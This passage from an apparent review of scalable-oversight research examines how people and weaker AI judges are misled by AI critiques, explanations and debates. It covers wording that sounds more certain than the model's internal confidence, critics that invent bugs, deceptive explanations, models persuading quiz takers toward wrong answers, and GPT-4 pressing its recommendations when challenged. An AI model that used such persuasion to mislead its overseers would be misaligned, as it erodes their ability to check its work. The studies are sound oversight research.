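The difference between 89% and 16.6% is probably due in part to effort, since leaving a comment in a review takes none, while adopting a suggestion means changing the program. Experiments that ask people only to keep or delete critiques may therefore overstate how often people would act on them.

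The developers in the experiment also focused on the code that the AI review had highlighted, which could lead them to overlook problems elsewhere. A critique can therefore make evaluators miss problems even if everything in it is true. The automated reviews had little effect on how many severe issues the developers found.

### Telling wrong claims from right ones

An overall adoption rate doesn't measure how people respond to wrong comments specifically, and research on this is scarce. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) cites a literature review that called human-AI collaboration in code review understudied.

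One recent experiment reports results separately for correct and incorrect claims, although it tested claims about code instead of critiques. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) asked 86 programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are statements of what must be true when a program runs (for instance, that a list is in alphabetical order). The programmers were right about 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones. They were about equally confident in both cases, so their confidence did not indicate when they had accepted a false claim.

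The programmers' own checking played the role of the reply in the earlier formula, defeating 49% of false objections (*w*) and 26% of true ones (*t*). They rejected false objections more often than true ones, but still let about half of the false ones through.

Critiques can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had human experts assess arguments about whether proposed programs were correct. The experts were fairly good at telling sound arguments from flawed ones, scoring 0.89 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of sound arguments they accepted with the share of accepted arguments that were sound. But they identified the actual error in a flawed argument only 60% of the time. When the argument's verdict was right and only its reasoning was wrong, they identified the error 26% of the time.

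Suppose a critic says that a program is faulty because of an invented bug, and the program has a different bug. A reviewer who agrees reaches the right verdict, and would be scored as correct if accuracy were based on verdicts alone. But the programmer may then fix the wrong thing, and if the critic is in training, the reviewer has rewarded it for inventing a bug.

Some of the experts' failures may be differences of opinion, since experts often disagreed about what was wrong with an argument. An AI model also judged whether each description matched the reference one. Even so, the best AI models outscored the experts on all three measures, with 0.97, 77% and 40%, so a person who overrules an AI critic is not necessarily correcting a mistake.

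### The baseline of trusting the model

When an AI is usually right, people who check its answers can make the final verdicts less accurate. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants scored four percentage points below the 75% they would have reached by always accepting the model's answer. Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had answered wrongly, and 72 of them (37.5%) got it right. Together with the overall score, this implies that they were right on about 82% of the questions the model had answered correctly. They therefore rejected about 100 right answers, more than the 72 wrong ones they caught.

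Even the 72 overstates how well people detected errors. In 20 of those conversations, the model switched to arguing for the right answer. In 40 others, participants did useful work, for instance by getting the model to contradict itself. The remaining 12 included slips, one case where the participant already knew the answer, and several where the participant had learned nothing useful.

Whether checking pays depends on how often the AI is right. Let *m* be the share of its answers that are right, *r* the share of right answers that people accept, and *c* the share of wrong answers that they catch. Their accuracy is then

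*m* *r* + (1 − *m*) *c*.

This is higher than *m*, the accuracy of always trusting the AI, only if

*m* < *c* / (*c* + 1 − *r*).

Two of the studies above and *EduPanel*, in which experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos, provide values for *r* and *c*.

| Study | Right outputs accepted (*r*) | Wrong outputs caught (*c*) | Checking beats trust if the AI is right less than |
|---|---|---|---|
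| *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* | 74% | 49% | 65% of the time |
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | about 82% | 37.5% | 68% of the time |
| *EduPanel* | 90% | 44% | 81% of the time |

The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but people caught fewer than half of the wrong outputs in every study. If the participants in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues had judged a model that was right 95% of the time in the same way, their judgments would have been correct only about 80% of the time.

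People would probably change their habits if they knew the model was that accurate. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) makes a related criticism of methods that decide when an AI should defer to a person. These methods usually treat the person's ability as fixed, although it changes with practice and the kind of help the person receives.

The calculation also assumes that misses and false alarms do equal harm. If a miss does five times as much harm, the same checking remains worthwhile until the model is right about 91% of the time. A supervisor may therefore want people to check an AI even if this lowers the number of correct verdicts.

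In some earlier successes, participants may have checked the model's answers very little. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to a model answered difficult questions more accurately than either the people or the model alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that on questions of factual knowledge, participants who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages on average than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 versus 5.6 in the original data, and 3.6 versus 5.8 in a replication). Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

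People who answer the questions they are confident about and accept the model's answers to the rest can be more accurate than either they or the model would be alone, without anyone detecting an error. Suppose a person is confident about 30% of the questions and gets 95% of those right, while the model is right 75% of the time on every kind of question. Combining their answers this way gives 81% accuracy. If the model is right 97% of the time, the same strategy gives 96.4%, slightly worse than accepting all of the model's answers.

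The message counts do not prove that people used this strategy. Participants may have sent more messages about harder questions, which they would have been more likely to get wrong anyway. The pattern was also absent from the reading-comprehension questions, so the strategy could explain at most half of the original result.

### Attempts to help people check

Recchia and colleagues tried two ways to improve on a plain conversation with a model. In the first experiment, half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before they talked to it. The argument for the answer the model had not chosen worked much like a critique of its choice. These participants moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate when that answer was wrong.

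Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group beat the model's 75%. The result is still encouraging for the use of critics, because the benefit appeared on the questions where people most needed help, and the team found no comparable loss on the other questions.

The second experiment gave people more time and outside sources. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on law, surgery and Lojban. Participants read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help them check its answer. For a question about translating "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", for example, the list included the two Lojban words that differed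 between the options.

The lists did not help. Participants with lists were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without. In the first of two waves of participants, people with lists did significantly worse. Both groups moved equally far towards GPT-4's wrong answers, but the group with lists moved less far towards its right ones, so the lists made people more doubtful only of right answers. The quality of the lists may partly explain this, since experts judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to help a non-expert.

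Online research also made participants in both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This happened in the second wave too, although those participants earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increased confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. A participant who confirmed any claim in GPT-4's explanation may have counted it as support for the conclusion. A critique made up mostly of true statements could gain credibility in the same way.

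Another possible explanation is that online sources are also confusing on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, so anyone who researched them would have become more confident in the wrong answer. Ten people in the experiment did their research without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they were right 73% of the time. That suggests GPT-4's answers added little to what people could find on their own, but the group was too small to establish why confidence rose. Two of the ten scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the answers.

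In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues stress that their results apply only to the simple methods they tested and provide little evidence about the wider prospects of scalable oversight. Neither experiment used a critic trained to find errors, and nobody replied to the model's explanation after the participant read it.

A different kind of help did improve people's accuracy in fact-checking. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested AI assistants that helped people verify claims made by other AI systems. People relied too heavily on an assistant that gave its verdict, explanation and confidence. When the assistant showed only search results and evidence, their trust better matched its reliability. Combining human and AI ratings based on the AI's confidence also gave better results than using either alone.

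A critic could work in the same way. In the lease example, it could show the tenant clause 14 and the sentence that limits that clause to business tenants, without saying that the chatbot is wrong. The tenant would still depend on the critic to select the right passages, but would have to draw the conclusion from the lease rather than from how confident the critic sounds.

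## Experiments on wrong explanations and confident wording

A critique contains a verdict, reasons for it, a tone of certainty and often a hint of who wrote it. Several experiments vary these elements separately, which helps explain why wrong critiques persuade judges. Most of these experiments test explanations or advice rather than critiques, but an explanation of why a true claim is false is much like a wrong critique of a correct answer.

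### Explanations that reach the wrong verdict

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 online workers to judge 20 Wikipedia-based claims each. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify, and half were false. Five groups of 16 received different kinds of help, including explanations that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, wrote from Wikipedia passages found by a search program. ChatGPT reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

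| What participants saw with the claim | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people with no help. With only 16 people in each group, the true drop could be anything from almost nothing to about 30 points. Participants spent as long on these claims as on the others, which suggests they noticed nothing wrong. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

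A team that measured only overall accuracy and speed would have missed this harm and preferred the explanations. People were right 74% of the time with explanations and 73% of the time with passages, and they took one minute per claim with explanations instead of two and a half.

People who resisted a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT said it was false that Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York, then wrote that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and been buried in New York City. A more capable model would contradict itself less often, so readers would lose their most useful warning.

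Showing people the passages along with the explanation only partly protected them from being misled. Their accuracy on the claims ChatGPT got wrong was 43%, compared with 54% for people who saw only the passages. That difference could be due to chance, but the result gives little support to the idea that evaluators will catch a wrong critique just because they can see the source. The passages also contained all the evidence needed for only about 82% of the claims.

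### Arguments for both sides as a remedy

One group in the same experiment read two arguments written by ChatGPT, one that the claim was true and one that it was false, as in a debate without rebuttals. Compared with showing a single explanation, this raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims that explanation got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on those it got right. Because the single explanation was usually right, the loss outweighed the gain. At these rates, overall accuracy with both arguments would be about 69%, and showing both would beat showing a single explanation only if that explanation were right less than 60% of the time.

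The opposing argument defeated about 32% of the wrong explanations (*w* in the earlier formula for replies) and 16% of the right ones (*t*). This gap is much smaller than in the debates about hidden stories, where debaters could answer each other and software verified their quotes.

Neither safeguard existed here. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. The argument for the claim repeated that rank, and the argument against it gave the correct one, fifth. A reader with no other source could not tell which was right.

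Even the improvement to 56% may be partly due to ChatGPT sometimes failing to argue for the wrong answer. In about 27% of cases, participants based their verdict on the fact that both arguments supported the same answer. They would not have this clue with a model that can argue either side well.

### The verdict and the reasons for it

A person who rejects a sound answer after reading a critique may have been persuaded by its reasons or may have just believed its verdict. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested these two effects separately in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. They asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), before and after seeing feedback from an AI system. Some people saw only a verdict, such as "This is false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3.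 Each person received some right verdicts and some wrong ones.

The published regression gives these average ratings after the feedback:

| AI feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict alone | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Right verdict with explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong verdict alone | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong verdict with explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

The wrong verdict caused most of the harm by bringing the ratings of true and false headlines close together, though people still rated true ones slightly higher. The wrong explanation moved each rating by only another quarter of a point, but that was enough for people to rate false headlines as more believable than true ones. Wrong explanations lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points compared with the ratings people gave before any feedback.

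Among a separate group of 610 people who rated trivia statements, the explanations had no significant effect beyond that of the verdict. A wrong verdict alone led them to rate false statements at about 3.5 and true ones at about 2.4. People may have some sense of whether a headline is plausible, and so need an argument to change their minds, but have no such sense about an obscure fact. If so, a critic that says "this is wrong" without giving a reason could do most of its harm on topics the judge knows least about.

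Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This does not show that lies are inherently more convincing, because participants probably began closer to the truth than to the falsehood, which left honest explanations less room to change their ratings. A critic that attacks sound answers has the same advantage whenever judges already believe those answers.

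The team classified an explanation as logically invalid if its reason, even when true, did not establish its verdict. Invalid reasons made people less willing to believe a false headline. In explanations used against a true headline, however, invalid reasons were not significantly less effective than valid ones. This second case is closer to a wrong critique of a sound answer, and it suggests that judges may find it hard to discount an objection that is true but has no bearing on the verdict, like the one about the landlord and the deposit.

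The team used a short set of trick questions to measure people's tendency to think before answering, and found that this tendency did not detectably protect them from deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were more inclined to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation. But participants could not question the AI system or hear from anyone who disagreed with it, and the team had selected the explanations for quality, so the results describe the effect of a well-made wrong critique that nobody challenges.

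### Advisers who argue for a wrong answer

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people could question whoever was trying to mislead them. In it, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-option questions drawn from sets on trivia, illusions and forecasting. Some worked alone, and others chatted with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders for successful persuasion. Those who chatted knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

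People working alone were right 70.2% of the time. When a persuader argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 78.0% with a human persuader and 82.4% with Claude. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 62.4% with a human and 55.1% with Claude. The warning therefore did not prevent persuaders from misleading people, and Claude lowered accuracy by about twice as much as a paid human did.

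When Claude argued for a wrong answer, people's accuracy fell by 15 points. This measures its influence better than how often they chose its answer (46%), because people working alone were already wrong on 30% of the questions. The fall was slightly larger than the 12-point gain when Claude argued for the right answer, so a quiz taker would benefit from listening to Claude only if it were right more than about 55% of the time. The AI models people use today are generally right more often than that on factual questions, though a critic that often raises false alarms might not be.

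A second experiment used DeepSeek v3 instead of Claude, and questions on finance and conspiracy theories instead of forecasts. Accuracy was 75.3% for people working alone and 57.8% when the model argued for the wrong answer. Both models are about two years old, and newer ones may well be more persuasive.

When Claude argued for a wrong answer, the share of quiz takers who followed it fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each successive question. The share did not fall significantly when Claude argued for a right answer, so people seem to have become better at recognising bad advice instead of just growing suspicious of all advice. The human persuaders' success rate stayed level.

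However, after quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude's advice less often in general, 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. A critic caught making false accusations may likewise lose influence over judges even when it is right. The quiz takers who caught Claude may also have been more sceptical to begin with, which could explain part of the difference.

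The experiment resembles consultancy, except that the adviser could switch sides between questions. It measures how well people resist a one-sided case when they can ask questions. It does not test a specific objection to a specific answer, and it has no opponent who could reply.

### Sounding sure, being sure and being right

Suppose the critic of the lease answer writes, "Clause 14 clearly forbids this." The word "clearly" makes the critic sound sure, but the language model behind it might give the objection only a 55% chance of being right. Researchers can estimate this internal confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. Of the objections it rates at 55%, only 40% might be right. A judge normally sees only the wording and has to guess both the model's confidence and its accuracy from it.

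*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the three in experiments with 301 people. Each participant read a language model's answers and explanations for 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered short trivia questions. The researchers had picked questions on which the models' internal confidence varied widely, so the models were right only 50 to 63% of the time.

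The study measured how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The models' internal confidence scored between 75% and 78%, but the confidence of participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 59 to 60%. On the multiple-choice questions, these participants also greatly overestimated how often the models were right. The models' wording did not convey most of the information about reliability in their internal confidence.

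Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Training on human preferences may reward the detailed, assured explanations that people like. A model may also generate text that fits the answer it has already given, however doubtful that answer was. Similarly, once a critic has written that clause 14 forbids leaving, the rest of its critique may argue only for that claim.

#### What hedged wording does

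In a further experiment with 179 of the participants, the team told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of the models' internal confidence or whether the answer was right. Participants' confidence rose with each increase in expressed certainty, with very strong evidence for all three models.

In the shortest version, the model gave only its answer and one of these phrases, so only the expressed certainty changed. The longer versions did not isolate certainty as well, because a model told to sound unsure also invented reasons for doubt. For example, when asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity, but in the unsure version it added that they might be moving in different directions.

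Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how many different phrases affected reliance in a simulated trivia task. People relied on 4% of answers introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 88% with "I'm sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". The neutral "I would answer it's" produced 68%. The percentages are nearly all multiples of four, as they would be with 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between similar phrases mean little, but the overall range is large for a change of a few words.

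These results show that hedging makes people less trusting. Its effect on their accuracy depends on which critiques are hedged. Suppose a judge acts on 90% of confidently worded critiques and 40% of hedged ones, whether or not they are correct. A verdict is right if the judge acts on a correct critique or ignores a wrong one.

| Wording of the critiques | Right verdicts if 60% of critiques are correct | Right verdicts if 30% are correct |
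|---|---|---|
| All sound sure | 58% | 34% |
| All hedged | 48% | 54% |
| Half hedged at random | 53% | 44% |
| Hedges on 75% of wrong and 25% of correct critiques | 65.5% | 56.5% |

Hedging every critique makes the judge less accurate if most critiques are correct and more accurate if most are wrong, but the gain comes only from ignoring a bad critic. Higher accuracy with hedged wording therefore does not show that people can tell right from wrong any better. The hedges in the last row do help people tell the difference, and those hedges separate right from wrong about as well as the models' internal confidence did.

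Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of such matching by keeping only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, participants' confidence was closer to the models' actual accuracy than it had been with ordinary explanations, and it separated right answers from wrong ones better. No participant had used a model whose wording consistently matched its confidence. People who did might learn to pay more attention to the hedges, so the benefit in practice could be larger.

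However, matched wording did not help participants answer the multiple-choice questions correctly. They mostly lacked the knowledge to improve on the model, and in 82% of responses they chose its answer. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. A participant who doubts the model's answer still has to work out which of the three other options is correct.

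A judge who has to accept or reject an answer is in a better position, because they can accept the answer if nothing else counts against it and the critique is probably wrong. Matched hedges might therefore improve verdicts on critiques more than they improved exam answers, but none of these experiments tested that.

A critic's hedging also has to reflect how likely the critique is to be correct. The study by Saunders and colleagues used a helpfulness score that predicted whether a person would accept a critique. A critic that chose its wording by such a score would sound most confident in the critiques that people were predicted to accept, even if they were wrong.

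#### Confident language in conversation

Liu and colleagues looked for signs of confidence in the persuaders' messages but did not change the wording. Claude used words such as "completely" and "totally" more often than people did, and persuaders who used them more were more successful. Hedges such as "maybe" and "probably" made no measurable difference.

This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because messages that contain "completely" may differ in other ways. For example, DeepSeek used these words more often than Claude and was less persuasive overall. The result for hedges doesn't necessarily conflict with the experiments on wording. Readers can easily overlook a "probably" somewhere in a conversation, but "I'm not sure" at the start of an answer affects how they treat everything that follows.

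Consultancies about technology made judges more confident but no more accurate, so judges' own certainty cannot replace an honest signal from the critic.

#### The effect of length

Longer explanations also made people more confident. Steyvers and colleagues compared bare statements of about nine words with short explanations of roughly 24 to 34 words and long ones of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Confidence rose with each increase in length, but people did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, a difference that could be due to chance.

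Length also swayed the online workers who read the freelance writers' arguments about stories. In critiques, length may be somewhat informative, since CriticGPT's longer critiques identified more real bugs. But they also included more invented ones, and a judge impressed by length will believe both.

The evidence that length makes arguments more persuasive is weaker in conversation. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and human persuaders about 14, but the number of words no longer significantly predicted Claude's success once Liu and colleagues accounted for its confident wording and other features.

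People may also check less when material is long or dense. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, found that evaluators rating AI answers over three rounds relied more on fluency and structure as the tasks became denser. The scoring forms also changed between rounds, so this is only weak evidence about the effect of length by itself.

### Who the judgment seems to come from

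A judge may give a critique more or less weight because an AI wrote it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10, supposedly by either a colleague or an AI grader, and a list showing which of the five answers were correct. The 5 was either too harsh, because four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8, or too generous, because only one was correct and the fair mark was 2. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

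| Error in the suggested mark | Average distance from the fair mark: colleague | Average distance from the fair mark: AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too generous (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected less of the harsh error when they believed that an AI had made it. The averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. The paper's headline figure of 22% comes from an estimate of 0.30 points, which adjusts for differences between the teachers, such as age and education. Random assignment makes the unadjusted comparison fair too, so the effect is probably around 0.2 to 0.3 points.

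For generous marks, the difference was in the opposite direction and not significant. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. However, a combined analysis found that the AI label had significantly different effects on the two kinds of error.

A harsh mark for good work is similar to a wrong critique of a sound answer, so the experiment suggests that people may accept an AI critic's false alarms slightly more often than a colleague's. But most of the error came from sticking too closely to the suggested mark, whether it was labelled as an AI's or a colleague's. Even with a colleague's harsh mark, the average error was equivalent to giving 6.6 instead of 8, although the list of correct answers made the fair mark easy to work out.

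Goulas and colleagues propose that teachers accepted the AI's harsh mark because they saw harshness as a sign of competence. The teachers' ratings fit this explanation poorly, since they rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both cases. They gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so their choice may have influenced the ratings.

The suggested mark also came without reasons, so the experiment cannot show how a label affects people reading an argument. In a follow-up registered as *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (2025), the same researchers plan to test whether context and explanations help teachers tell good AI grades from bad ones.

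Authorship labels on persuasive text seem to matter even less. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans messages about public policies. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* that the messages moved people's views by almost ten percentage points on average, whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author. Most participants believed the label they saw.

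Telling judges that a critique comes from an AI is therefore unlikely to keep them from being misled by it. But the policy experiment can't show whether labels make judges more accurate, because its questions had no right answer. A label might still affect judges who know how reliable the critic has been, but participants in both experiments weren't given that information.

The label also cannot explain why Claude misled more quiz takers than human partners did, because those quiz takers did not know whether their partner was Claude or a person. The difference must come from something in Claude's messages.

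### A model that argues back

Judges can also question a critic or challenge an AI's answer. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers examined 4,339 of their prompts and classified the persuasion methods in GPT-4's responses.

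When the consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically defended it with more statistics and supporting detail. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be open, but kept its conclusion. With further challenges, it argued more intensely and used a wider mix of logical arguments, claims to credibility and attempts at rapport. It might tell a consultant "You are correct in your assessment" without changing the recommendation.

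Here the consultants acted as critics, and GPT-4 supplied the rebuttals. If a model defends everything equally forcefully, a person checking its work may drop a valid objection. A judge who questions an AI critic about a false charge could face the same problem, because the critic may respond with a longer, more polished version of the charge.

The evidence for this is limited. Walsh reports no comparison group and no figures for how often GPT-4 was wrong or how often the consultants gave in. The researchers also counted calculations and step-by-step reasoning as methods of persuasion, but a model that was right would also use these when asked to justify its answer. The study describes how GPT-4 responded to being checked, but it cannot show how much those responses misled anyone.

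In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the model sometimes switched from a wrong answer to the right one during the conversation.

The consulting study recommends checking facts outside the chat and using a separate AI model to criticise the first model's output. An outside source can expose an error in the answer or the objection to it. A second model may catch errors that the first would defend, but it can also raise false alarms, and the person in charge must then check two persuasive systems.

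## Experiments with model judges and with models trained to convince

Researchers can run experiments with AI judges that would be too expensive with human ones. A model can judge an answer without a critique and then judge it again with one, with no memory of its first judgment. Kenton and colleagues made about five million model calls to compare debate and consultancy on nine sets of questions.

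The error rates from these experiments do not apply to people. Carro and colleagues found that debates that helped human judges did little for most of the model judges they tried. A model judge often comes from the same family as the critic, so the two may overlook the same mistakes. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that developers mostly train models to answer questions directly, which would leave them with little practice at weighing a dispute. An explanation of when critiques help and when they mislead may still apply to people, and researchers can test whether it does.

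### When the judge can see everything

Kenton and colleagues mainly used Gemini Pro 1.5 as the advocate and weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but when no text was hidden from the judge, debate hardly improved on letting the judge answer alone. GPT-3.5 gained from debate (p = 0.037), while Gemini Pro 1.0 did not gain significantly. Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself than when it answered alone.

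Cutting the debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect. Neither did letting the second debater read the first one's argument before speaking, although this gave the second debater the last word.

The team also examined the sessions in which an advocate defended the answer it would have chosen itself. Without an opponent, the advocate convinced the judge about as often when its answer was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent, judges accepted far fewer wrong answers but also somewhat fewer right ones, the same trade-off that appeared among human judges of COVID-19 claims. Judges accepted fewer right answers partly because the rules made the opponent attack the advocate's answer even when it was right.

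### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues dropped that rule. A proposer model solved a problem, and a critic running on the same model said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In a full debate, the proposer and critic also exchanged two rounds of speeches, while in consultancy only the proposer spoke. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from example grids.

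Debate scored 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points higher than consultancy in three pairings of debater and judge. In the other two, the differences were 1.4 and −0.2 points, indistinguishable from zero. A month later, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics problems and published the scores for four formats:

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution alone | Solution and defence (consultancy) | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
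|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
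| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The scores are macro-F1, the team's average of separate scores for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts, and a perfect judge scores 1.

Adding one critique to the solution raised the score by between 14 and 18.5 points in the first three rows and by about 7 points for the larger Qwen pairing in maths. In the other four rows, it changed the score by less than 2.5 points in either direction.

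Critics look more useful when debate is compared with consultancy than when it is compared with showing the judge the bare solution. With gpt-oss in maths, debate beat consultancy by 6.4 points but did no better than the bare solution. The proposer's one-sided defence had misled the judge in consultancy, and debate only reversed that effect. Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight pairings as successes for debate, but debate beat the bare solution in only four.

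In the three pairings that succeeded on puzzles and code, debate reduced misses by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points compared with consultancy, while false alarms stayed roughly level. A reader of the post objected that macro-F1 favours judges who give both verdicts about equally often, which could make debate look better than it was. The team replied that plain accuracy had risen by 7.6 to 10.9 points in the same pairings.

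The wording of the judge's instructions affected the size of debate's advantage. The original prompt for the code tasks encouraged scepticism and produced many more false alarms without a matching fall in misses. With a simpler prompt, the consultancy score rose, and debate's advantage in the larger Qwen pairing shrank from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

#### Why rebuttals made no difference

Removing the two rounds of speeches left the results almost unchanged. In the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the speeches on 94 to 99% of problems. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a single independent critique gives most of the benefit at lower cost.

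This result gives little evidence about whether a rebuttal can defeat a misleading critique. The test removed both sides' later speeches, so it did not isolate the effect of the proposer's reply. The critics also gained nothing by raising false objections. Most of their errors were approving a faulty solution rather than inventing a flaw, so there were few false objections for a rebuttal to answer.

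### Checking an objection or taking it on trust

Elasky and colleagues attribute the successes and failures to whether two conditions hold. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's objection against the solution instead of just deciding whether to believe it.

In every pairing, the debater was better at assessing solutions than at producing them, so this cannot explain why only some of them failed. The critic's advantage over the judge is consistent with the failures on code, where it was slightly negative for gpt-oss and 0.7 points for the smaller Qwen models.

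Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe one case in which a critique worked and one in which it failed. In the successful case, a program had to construct a tree, a branching structure that starts from a single root. The tree had to have *n* nodes, and the sizes of its subtrees had to add up to *s*. (A node's subtree consists of the node and everything below it.) The root's subtree contains all *n* nodes, and each of the other *n* − 1 subtrees contains at least one, so the total cannot be less than

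*n* + (*n* − 1) = 2*n* − 1.

The program rejects only totals smaller than *n*, so it continues when *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. No such tree exists, since the smallest possible total for *n* = 3 is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5.

Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs and one trivial case, then accepted the program. The critic pointed out the minimum and gave an input that broke the program. The judge then derived the minimum itself, traced the case *n* = 3, *s* = 3 and rejected the program. This took only a short calculation that the judge had not done without the critic, and did not require solving the problem.

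The failure came from the gpt-oss pairing. The program used a formula that was right when *n* was at least 1 but wrong when *n* was 0, and the critic correctly flagged the error. The judge wrote out a table of checks, but the row for *n* = 0 relied on a special case that the program did not contain. When *n* is 0, the program's loop never runs, the variable *m* keeps its starting value of 1, and the program prints 4. The judge confidently dismissed the objection despite having written what looked like a careful check, so a judge's written reasoning is not proof that it checked the program.

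To see how common this was, the team reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict and recorded whether it had done its own checking. In the three successful pairings, judges checked in 78–100% of transcripts, whatever the format. In the gpt-oss pairing, the rate fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one, and in the smaller Qwen pairing from 61–67% to 25–53%. Having a critic seems to have led the weaker judges to check less themselves.

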